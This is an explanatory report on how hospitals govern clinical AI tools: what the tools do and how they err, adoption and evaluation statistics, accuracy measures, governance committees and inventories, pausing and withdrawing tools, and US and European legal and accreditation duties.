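# Governing clinical AI tools in hospitals: staff challenge, review and withdrawal

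## Clinical AI tools in hospitals and the terms used to govern them

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to inform or carry out part of patient care. Hospitals use these tools to estimate which inpatients are about to deteriorate, move urgent scans up the queue, write consultation notes and, in some places, deal with patients and paperwork directly. Some of the models are essentially weighted checklists of the kind medicine has used for decades. Others are large language models, which produce new text. All of them are sometimes wrong, and a hospital that uses them has to decide who approves a tool, who may question it and who can switch it off.

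The governance committee is the hospital body that approves, reviews and can stop clinical AI tools. A tool owner is the named person accountable for one tool in use; many hospitals name two, one clinical and one technical. Staff challenge a tool when they question it in any way, from overriding it to asking the committee to stop it. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow one output. An AI-related safety event is an incident or near miss to which a tool's output, failure or use may have contributed.

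### What the tools do and what their errors look like

Risk scores are built into the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a patient's notes, results and orders. A model calculates the score from vital signs, laboratory values and other entries in the record. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of EHRs, offers a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for patients in the emergency department or on the wards, and the hospital's system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor can often recognise a false alarm by examining the patient. But if the score stays low while a patient gets worse, the system raises no alert, and the miss is discovered only if someone notices the decline unaided or a later review compares scores with outcomes.

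Image triage tools analyse scans as they arrive and move suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's list. A false positive takes up the radiologist's time and moves other patients down the list. A false negative leaves an urgent scan in the ordinary queue, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. The radiologist who eventually opens the scan can notice the mistake, perhaps hours late, but the ward doctor who ordered it knows only that the report has not arrived.

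Ambient scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a structured note. Related tools summarise a chart for a nursing handover or draft a discharge summary. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that AI tools can produce outputs that look plausible but are clinically inappropriate. A faulty note, for example, reads as smoothly as a sound one, but may include something nobody said (a hallucination) or leave something out. HealthDay (2026) reported on a comparison of 11 scribes for the Veterans Health Administration, in which the software did worse than human note-writers across five simulated scenarios. Omissions worried the researchers most. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told HealthDay that his scribe misses emotional tone, which can matter more than the words with manic patients. The clinician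 who was in the room can catch such errors by reading the note carefully before signing it. A doctor who opens the chart later cannot see what is missing, though patients sometimes can if they read their own visit summary.

Agents carry out tasks, such as answering a patient's message or assembling a request to an insurer, with little or no human approval between the steps. Their errors are therefore actions, and a patient may be the first person to encounter them. A simple forerunner was the virtual navigator that Baptist Health South Florida dropped, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. It was meant to guide patients to the right level of care, but in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options existed. Patients have little reason to doubt such advice because it sounds cautious, and the fault shows only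 when someone compares many conversations with what the patients needed.

### How widely hospitals use them

The best national figures come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their information technology. ONC, the federal health IT office, reported in a September 2025 data brief that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI means models that classify patients or give them a risk score. Generative AI, which creates new text or images, was less common. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals in the same survey used it and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year.

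Hospitals exceeded those plans. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate from the 2025 survey that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, with 77% using generative AI and 69% predictive AI. They describe the generative figure as more than double that of the year before, which slightly overstates the growth because the 77% includes tools that run outside the EHR and the 2024 figure does not. Within the EHR alone, the share rose from 31.5% to 61%. The gap between their 69% for predictive AI and ONC's 71% is not evidence that use fell, because the questions differed and ONC left out hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. Only about half of hospitals replied in either year, though the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest.

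| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' course or risks | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 59% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Drafting discharge summaries | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handover | 33% |
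| Patient-facing chatbots | 32% |

The survey had no entry for AI agents. The closest entries were chatbots and the use of AI to generate prior authorisations, which are requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. In the survey, 30% of hospitals used AI to generate these requests.

Hospitals with any AI reported about nine of the 16 listed uses on average. Among users of predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR supplier; among users of generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties. A committee is therefore usually responsible for many tools from more than one maker. ONC found that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Some gaps are smaller for generative AI. In the 2025 data, critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, trailed others on predictive AI but showed no statistically significant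 lag on generative AI. About 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but not predictive AI, so they are learning to oversee AI using the type whose errors are hardest to count.

### Measuring how often a tool is right

For a tool that flags patients, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a tool predicts a 20% risk of some event for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have it.

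A real case shows how the first three fit together. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters they analysed involved sepsis. They chose the alert threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%, and specificity there came to 83%. Take 1,000 such encounters. Of the 41 patients with sepsis, the tool flags 25 and misses 16. Of the 959 without it, the tool flags 17%, or 163. Staff who respond to all 188 flagged patients will find sepsis in 25 of them, a PPV of 13%. As a formula, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition:

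PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same tool is used in a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its PPV drops to about 7%. Most of the patients it screens there do not develop sepsis, and they account for most of the alerts.

PPV also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate test of the same Epic model, reports a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is closer to what staff would face if the hospital did not silence repeat alerts.

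Makers tend to quote another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the tool ranks patients, so doubling every predicted risk would ruin calibration without changing the AUROC. A tool with a respectable AUROC can also have a poor PPV. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a model for predicting readmission that ranked patients reasonably well but was wrong about most of those it flagged as high-risk. A team that receives ten such alerts in a week and sees only one or two of the patients come back soon stops reading them.

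None of this applies directly to an AI scribe, because a scribe does not flag patients. Evaluators of generative tools have to check the text itself for omissions and fabricated content, which requires someone to compare it with a record of what was said.

### Why a tool that passed its tests elsewhere can fail in a particular hospital

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 external tests of Epic's predictive models and compared the pooled results with the company's own. The deterioration index performed about as well as Epic had reported, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80. Three of the five models with pooled results performed worse than Epic had reported. The first version of the sepsis model reached 0.65, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, and the end-of-life index reached 0.76 against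 0.89. Results also varied widely between hospitals and patient groups. Across nine hospitals in one study, the sepsis model ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The readmission model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on general inpatients at three Duke hospitals, but 0.51 on a small group of Duke patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model beat the first at all four of their sites, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, after each site had tuned it on local data. Results still varied between hospitals, with PPV ranging from 13% to 26%. The score threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer of its septic patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

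Wong and colleagues offer several explanations. Sepsis present on arrival is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay, and 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. The model also did less well at the specialist referral centres, whose patients are more complex. A third explanation is laboratory timing. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a complete blood count is back, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis during that period. The researchers excluded those patients from the analysis. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. How quickly a hospital draws and processes blood depends on its own workflow, so a test at another site could not have revealed it.

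Even a tool that starts well can drift, meaning that its performance changes over time as patients, practice, data or software change. The American Medical Association gives the example of a mortality index that feeds into a larger tool, where a change in the index's inputs also changes what clinicians see. In pathology, a new scanner or a different tissue stain can have a similar effect. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats such decline as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a test in which 91% of 128 model-dataset pairings from several fields degraded, but cautions against reading that as a forecast for pathology tools.

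A tool's alerts can make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition researchers later use to label the patient septic. They found no rise in sepsis rates after launch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely at their sites.

### Why governing the tool falls to the hospital

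The maker tests a model on the data it has, and a regulator, if one is involved, mainly judges the product. Neither sees how many alerts a particular ward ignores or how late its blood counts arrive. The hospital has records of its own patients' outcomes and can change the alert threshold, retrain staff or turn the tool off. AHRQ therefore advises hospitals to monitor real-world performance and compare it with the vendor's figures.

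Many tools have had no federal review. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes US oversight as fragmented, with the Food and Drug Administration covering software that counts as a medical device, while many documentation and administrative tools fall outside its authority and sometimes outside any federal regulation. Scribe software is the most common use of AI in American hospitals, and Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told HealthDay that no federal safeguard exists to vet it.

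Patients and their families often notice medical harm early, but they are a weaker check on clinical AI because, as Joyce and colleagues observe, it is largely invisible to them. Clinicians do not always know that what they see on the screen comes from a model. When they do know, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong) may keep them from objecting. Although hospitals are best placed to govern these tools, Joyce and colleagues report that many health systems lack the expertise and information to anticipate how the tools might affect patients. They also fear that the gap between rich and poor hospitals will widen.

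### Pause, withdrawal, retirement and decommissioning

Governing a tool includes being able to stop using it. A pause means switching a tool off temporarily while staff investigate a problem. Withdrawal means removing a tool permanently because it performs badly, causes harm or brings too little benefit. Retirement means permanently removing a tool that worked but that the hospital no longer needs, for instance because its EHR supplier now provides the same function. Decommissioning is the ordered process of taking a tool out of service, whatever the reason.

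Published sources do not always distinguish retirement from withdrawal. Becker's Hospital Review lists Baptist Health's navigator as "retired", but the hospital dropped it for poor results and low use, which makes it a withdrawal. The same article includes a billing tool, although FMOL Health, in Louisiana, ended the contract before the tool went live. The Digital Medicine Society, a professional body for digital health, recommends an escalation path of "pause → recalibrate → retire", where "retire" also means withdrawal. If a hospital records a failed tool as retired, the next department that wants to buy it will not see from the record that it failed.

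Decommissioning involves more than switching off a model. *Decommission*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, applies the term to the whole production system and distinguishes it from retiring a single model or dataset. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies but easy to apply to hospitals, also includes moving the data, recording the lessons and telling the people affected.

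*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* lists measures short of removal, including restricting a tool to defined contexts and rolling it back to an earlier validated version. It lists decommissioning or recall for risks that the hospital cannot reduce to an acceptable level. All of these steps carry risks. The EHR may depend on the tool in ways that make it hard to return quickly to the earlier version, and clinicians who have adapted their work to the tool's outputs can make new mistakes when those outputs suddenly change or disappear.

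## Setting up a committee, an inventory and named owners

A hospital can refuse an AI tool, or switch one off, only if somebody has the authority to do so and the staff know who that is. The University of Wisconsin's health system (UW Health) first gave each tool its own working group and an executive sponsor to endorse it. According to Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, each group examined its own tool closely, but nobody could see all the tools at once or hold them to the same standard. UW Health therefore put the groups under a central committee, which reports to the existing clinical and informatics leadership.

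### Who has the final say

For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox (2024) worked with six US health systems that had set up AI governance, and they also interviewed several others. The systems differed in who could put a tool into use or withdraw it. In some, the person whose budget paid for the tool decided. In others, the decision was made by the review team, a larger committee, or executives who had heard the reviewers' recommendation. Some committees could veto a tool, while others could only raise concerns and suggest ways to reduce the risk.

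A committee that only advises can have its advice set aside without anyone formally overruling it. Parker and colleagues describe a committee recommending against a tool that decision-makers call a high priority, and then having to find ways to make it safer. This may well improve the tool, but it leaves the committee's objection without a formal answer. The problem is likely to be worst where the budget holder decides, because the budget holder may have asked for the tool. There is a reasonable case for giving executives the last word, because they answer for the whole hospital and can compare a tool with other uses of the money. This works only if they take the committee's advice seriously, which is why Parker and colleagues want the committee to have an open line of communication with them.

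CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, gives its committee more power. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association's account of a panel at its leadership summit, describes a 25-member body drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other departments. The committee dropped the vendor of CommonSpirit's AI scribe during contract renegotiations because the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. It has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. CommonSpirit has 260 AI tools in use, but the account does not report how many uses were proposed, so the rejection rate is unknown. The scribe case was also fairly easy to decide, because a vendor either accepts the terms on patient data or does not, whereas evidence that a tool performs badly is usually open to dispute.

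Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and teams from several disciplines approve tools within their own areas. This brings AI issues directly to the board, but it could recreate UW Health's original problem unless somebody keeps track of all the tools together.

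A hospital can also give the work to one person. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, proposes a chief health AI officer who vets new tools, looks after existing ones and phases out those that perform poorly. The paper compares this to how hospitals manage drugs. One officer can act faster than a committee of 25, which matters if a tool has to be switched off overnight, but the hospital then needs a deputy with the same powers. Whichever design a hospital chooses, Joyce and colleagues advise it to decide in advance who makes the final decision on safety and how a serious problem reaches senior leaders.

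### Members and scope

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, which pools recommendations from published frameworks, calls for a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients. UW Health's committee has most of these, including a law professor and staff from the diversity office. Many of the health systems that Parker and colleagues consulted wanted to include patients, but faced legal and practical difficulties in showing outsiders the full review, and struggled to find or train people who could follow it. Some brought in ethics specialists instead or consulted existing patient committees, though a patient committee consulted only occasionally will see only the tools that staff choose to bring to it.

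The committee also needs a defined scope. UW Health's committee oversees any AI that affects clinical care, including forecasts of bed capacity and length of stay. It excludes purely financial models, such as one that predicts whether a bill will be paid, and the university's research ethics board handles research tools. It may also exclude AI inside a medical device approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. This applies only if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is well documented. The exemption saves work but carries some risk, because a hospital may still need to stop using a model it cannot change.

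A committee that reviews only diagnostic and treatment tools will miss administrative tools, which can also affect care. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool that clinicians examined at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The tool used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss an appointment, then double-booked their slots. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. UCSF chose instead to offer the patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare.

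### How a proposal moves through review

Most committees cannot examine every tool in equal depth, so they sort proposals by risk. Joyce and colleagues recommend basing the depth of review on how severe a patient safety event could be and how likely it is. Parker and colleagues give the example of a hospital that only registers billing software but fully reviews anything that directly affects patients.

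At UW Health, the person who wants a tool fills in the first part of an intake form and takes it to the central committee. If the committee takes the proposal forward, it sets up a sub-committee with the right expertise for that tool. The sub-committee tests the tool on UW Health's own data, looking at sensitivity, PPV, alarm rates, fairness and cost, and completes the form, which is required for approval. It continues to meet after launch, so people who understand the tool keep monitoring it, but this takes considerable staff time. UW Health had nine applications under this system in 2022, and a health system with CommonSpirit's 260 tools could hardly staff a sub-committee for each.

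Bryan Health instead uses five standing specialist workgroups: clinical; IT and security; legal and compliance; quality; and data analytics. Their leaders first decide whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, each workgroup applies its own set of 12 questions. The leaders combine the answers into a single risk profile and return it to the team introducing the tool, so that the team can deal with problems early. Because the same specialists see every major proposal, they can compare proposals. When Joyce and colleagues described the system in March 2026, Bryan Health was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after launch.

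Joyce and colleagues, of the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy and Duke Health, advise hospitals to use two teams. The deployment team gathers the evidence, plans how to manage the risks and puts the tool into use. The governance team decides what questions the evidence must answer, reviews it and reports to the main committee. The teams should share no members "if possible", which keeps a tool's advocates from judging their own proposal. UW Health's sub-committees come closer to combining the two jobs, because they help fit a tool into clinical routine and also assess its performance. The central committee therefore has to provide the independent check.

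Large health systems must also decide how much to leave to individual hospitals. Parker and colleagues found that some reviewed tools centrally but let local sites make the decision, while others centralised legal and privacy checks but left sites to assess clinical performance. Local review can take account of different patients and routines, but sites may repeat each other's work.

There is plenty of advice on how to design governance. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), a systematic review, found 19 governance frameworks for health systems and concluded that most fail to capture how governance develops in practice. The accounts of UW Health, Bryan Health and CommonSpirit come largely from people who run or advise these programmes, and none compares the results of different designs.

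### The inventory and the owners

A committee cannot oversee a tool it does not know about. Joyce and colleagues recommend requiring every clinical AI tool to be listed in a central, searchable inventory. Each entry should give the tool's purpose, intended users and conditions of use, and name the person accountable for it. Many health systems also record the vendor, data inputs, model version, approval status and known risks. If the laboratory plans to change a blood test, staff can search the recorded data inputs for every model that uses the result.

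*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the inventory also list the patients for whom each tool is suitable and any prohibited uses. It also advises the hospital to keep its own record of the version in use. Otherwise, after an incident, the hospital may have to ask the vendor which version was running that day.

Tools in use before the committee existed need inventory entries too. Some health systems in Parker and colleagues' study were registering them retrospectively, and UW Health put its older tools through a shortened review. Outside pressure helped in California, where the attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives in September 2022, asking for a list of their commercial decision-making tools and the people responsible for checking them for unequal effects.

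Duke Health names a clinical owner and a model owner for each tool, and both help investigate incidents involving it. A tool bought from a vendor still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and some hospitals appoint a member of the IT staff. When an owner leaves or changes jobs, somebody has to reassign the role. The hospital can easily find tools that need a new owner by comparing the owners listed in the inventory with its current staff.

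An owner also needs to know which decisions are theirs. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a large hospital in Hebei, China, that set up a medical AI laboratory to take responsibility for its tools. The hospital still had to suspend one tool temporarily because it was unclear who had authority over model updates.

In the ONC data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI. Among those users, 74% held more than one body or group accountable for evaluating their models. Two-thirds had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders and 3% named nobody on the survey's list. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and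 auditors all check the same models. That works if each group knows what the others are doing. The survey did not ask who had the final say, so some of these hospitals may have several evaluators but no one who can stop a tool.

### AI that arrives without a proposal

Liao and colleagues admit that UW Health's committee may not know about AI that is part of a broader product and not marketed as an algorithm. Software updates make this problem harder to control. Hospitals told Parker and colleagues that they often disagreed with their vendors about which changes were big enough to require a warning, including the addition of AI to a product that had none. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a July meeting of about 50 people, mostly from health systems. It describes AI features switching on inside personnel and business software already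 under contract, without the intake committee seeing them.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, a possible sign of the same problem. The American Hospital Association changed some of the survey's answer options that year, which may explain part of the rise.

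Hospitals can find out about some of these tools by having purchasing and IT staff alert the committee. They can also require vendors by contract to announce any change that may affect safety, and review the tool again after each announcement. Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health told the July meeting that no health system can monitor every product, and predicted that hospitals will choose vendors partly by how well the vendors do the monitoring. That may be realistic, but it leaves vendors to report faults in their own products.

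Staff also bring in their own tools, so an inventory of what the hospital has bought will leave out some of what its clinicians use. When a moderator asked people at the meeting whether they would be tempted to use their favourite AI at work if they could get away with it, almost all raised their hands. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, is trying to offer an approved platform good enough to bring 80% to 90% of such use back under its governance.

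### How many hospitals check their tools

The best-known figures come from Paige Nong and colleagues, who analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports their finding that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had used their own data to check them for accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients. Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024 are much higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, mostly because they counted differently.

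| Type of check | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The 82% includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Nong and colleagues' 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, so they should be compared with the equivalent 2024 figures, 71% and 57%. Huang and colleagues found nearly identical increases in the same surveys. The share of hospitals doing any checks hardly changed, but those that did them checked more of their models.

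Everson and colleagues found in the 2024 survey that about 47% of hospitals carried out all three checks on most or all of their predictive models, while 33% did none of them on that scale. Of the second group, 28% were already using generative AI within the EHR.

These surveys can show how common a practice is, but not how well hospitals do it. The person thought to know most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital. Respondents were asked what share of models their hospital had evaluated, but not how many patients the evaluation included, what it found or whether it led to any changes. A year-long study and a brief check could therefore both count as an evaluation. In 2024, 82% of respondents said their hospital had checked at least some of its models for accuracy and 15% did not know, so only about 3% could have said it had checked none.

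The response rate fell from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and independent. Weighting cannot correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had little to report. If many hospitals did this, the true figures are lower. The evaluation questions also covered only predictive models, not scribes or chatbots.

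### Hospitals without analysts

In 2024, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. A year earlier the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap grew from 22 percentage points to 35. The small fall among independents may be chance.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, probably because building and testing require similar skills. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% of hospitals in the study relied entirely on models from their EHR supplier. A small rural hospital that buys a ready-made tool needs a local test more than a teaching hospital that built one for its own patients, but is less able to do it.

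Parker and colleagues found that some governance teams had only one to three people. These teams sometimes focused on the developer's performance figures, privacy, legal compliance and compatibility with existing software, and judged local performance from pilots or a review after launch. With so few people, a hospital can hardly keep its deployment and governance teams separate.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* tested a model that predicts which patients need outreach, and concluded that a part-time statistical analyst could run the same bias checks on a vendor's model. Many more hospitals could then do this work, although an analyst also needs usable data and enough patients. Suppose a small hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis in a year and its tool flags 12 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so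 a year of data would not show whether the tool was good or poor.

Small hospitals therefore need to share data as well as staff. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that collects results from some AI tools at many hospitals and reports back to each one. Nong has suggested technical assistance modelled on the regional centres that the federal government set up to help hospitals adopt EHRs. Parker and colleagues want well-resourced health systems to share their forms and monitoring procedures. This would cost little, but the recipients would still have to do the checking themselves.

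### Whether review holds up useful tools

Review takes time, and if a tool works, patients go without it in the meantime. Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, displays the number 120 beside the figures on his AI dashboard. He says that many people died in North American hospital car parks and garages in the previous year, and he uses the number to remind colleagues that AI is not the only danger in a hospital. The comparison is little help in judging the risks of any particular tool. But his underlying point is fair. Turning down a useful tool can also harm patients, and staff don't file incident reports about that harm.

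Tian and colleagues argue more fully against waiting. They say that a hospital cannot design all its governance in advance, because disputes over data, responsibility and updates appear only once people use the tools, and that a hospital that insists on a complete system first may never get beyond pilots. Their evidence comes from 18 months at one hospital, documented partly by people involved in the work. One tool handled more than 24,000 patient interactions, which shows that it stayed in use but not that it helped anyone. The hospital set up its AI laboratory before it introduced the tools widely, and completed a regulatory filing before it switched on its cancer decision-support tool. The case therefore supports having a small governance structure in place before tools are widely introduced, then adding to it.

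Hospitals usually try to avoid delays by sorting proposals by risk. Bryan Health's first step is meant to let low-risk proposals skip the full review. Intermountain aims to reach a decision within 30 days, though AHA does not report how often it succeeds. WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals serving mainly rural and small communities, advises others to gain experience with low-risk tools before trying complex ones.

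This approach depends on classifying each tool correctly the first time, often from little more than a short form and the vendor's description. UCSF's scheduling tool could easily have been classified as office software. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to treat language models used in or near clinical care as a meaningful risk, even though many look like clerical aids. A tool's risk can also change after approval. If a hospital buys an AI scribe to write notes and an update adds suggested diagnoses, the committee has to classify it again.

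## Meeting legal and accreditation duties

Most AI law regulates the company that makes a tool. Under the European Union's AI Act, a hospital that buys one is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and deployers have fewer duties than makers. The United States has no general federal law on how hospitals must supervise clinical AI. American hospitals must follow a civil rights rule, a rule on reporting injuries from medical devices and scattered state laws, and their main accreditor offers voluntary guidance. The EU has the most direct legal duty to stop using a dangerous tool, but in July 2026 it postponed the rules that contain that duty. England has a safety standard that NHS hospitals must follow for all health software, though it was not written with machine learning in mind.

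### Joint Commission guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit body whose accreditation many US hospitals use to qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, written with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance has seven elements and covers both clinical and administrative tools.

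| Element | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Make a formal body responsible for AI, include someone with technical expertise, and keep the board informed of uses, outcomes and possible harm |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and, when appropriate, tell patients that AI directly affects their care |
| Data security and use | Encrypt data, restrict access, and limit by contract what vendors may do with it |
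| Quality monitoring | Test tools locally after launch, and more often if they inform clinical decisions |
| Blinded reporting of safety events | Record AI-related safety events internally and share them, without names, with an independent body |
| Risk and bias assessment | Ask vendors about known risks, and check for bias before and after launch |
| Education and training | Train staff in the proper use and limits of each tool |

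Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as non-binding. The part on monitoring is probably the most useful to a governance committee. It recommends deciding during contract negotiations who will monitor a purchased tool, and setting up a channel for the vendor to report updates and the hospital to report faults.

None of the seven elements covers pausing or withdrawing a tool. The governance body's tasks include "lifecycle management", but the guidance does not explain what that involves when a tool fails. It covers little about human oversight beyond training and a brief mention of keeping people in the decision-making process. A hospital could therefore follow every element and still have nobody with the power to switch a tool off. The two organisations present the document as a high-level first step and planned to follow it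 with more detailed playbooks.

The certification based on this work launched on 1 June 2026, according to Coronis Health's *First of Its Kind*. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In July, the New Jersey hospital network Hackensack Meridian Health announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it was the first to earn the certificate.

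The certificate is voluntary and applies to the organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the programme does not validate individual tools, so a certified hospital may still use a poor sepsis model. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals at any stage of AI governance could adopt the programme. That makes it accessible to small hospitals, but also suggests that certified hospitals will differ a good deal in how closely they check their tools.

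Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. In a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask why the hospital did not follow its accreditor's recommendations, although a judge need not treat them as the legal standard of care.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as most hospitals do. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a neural network. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains that, from 1 May 2025, a hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify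 tools that use any of those characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. An unofficial copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile (2024), checked for updates in February 2026, still contained both duties.

The regulation leaves the choice of measures to the hospital. The Office for Civil Rights suggests auditing tools in real use, telling patients about risky ones, and having staff override and report decisions that may be discriminatory. In one of its examples, an older equation for estimating kidney function gave different results for Black patients, which led to fewer referrals to specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital could withdraw the equation and use a version that does not adjust for race, or keep it and make sure that Black patients did not lose out on referrals or transplant places. The office expects more of a large hospital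 with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small provider.

Section 1557 does little to protect patients from tools that are simply inaccurate, because a model that misses sepsis equally often in every group does not discriminate. The duty to identify tools does not cover a model that uses none of the listed characteristics as inputs, even if it works worse for one group, though the general ban on discrimination still applies. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* adds that the definition excludes scheduling, staffing and medical coding tools. UCSF's scheduling tool, which used ethnicity as an input, would therefore probably have fallen outside these two duties.

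Hospitals must also report serious harm from medical devices. Under FDA regulations, a hospital that learns a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is optional. The reporting rule does not require the hospital to stop using the device.

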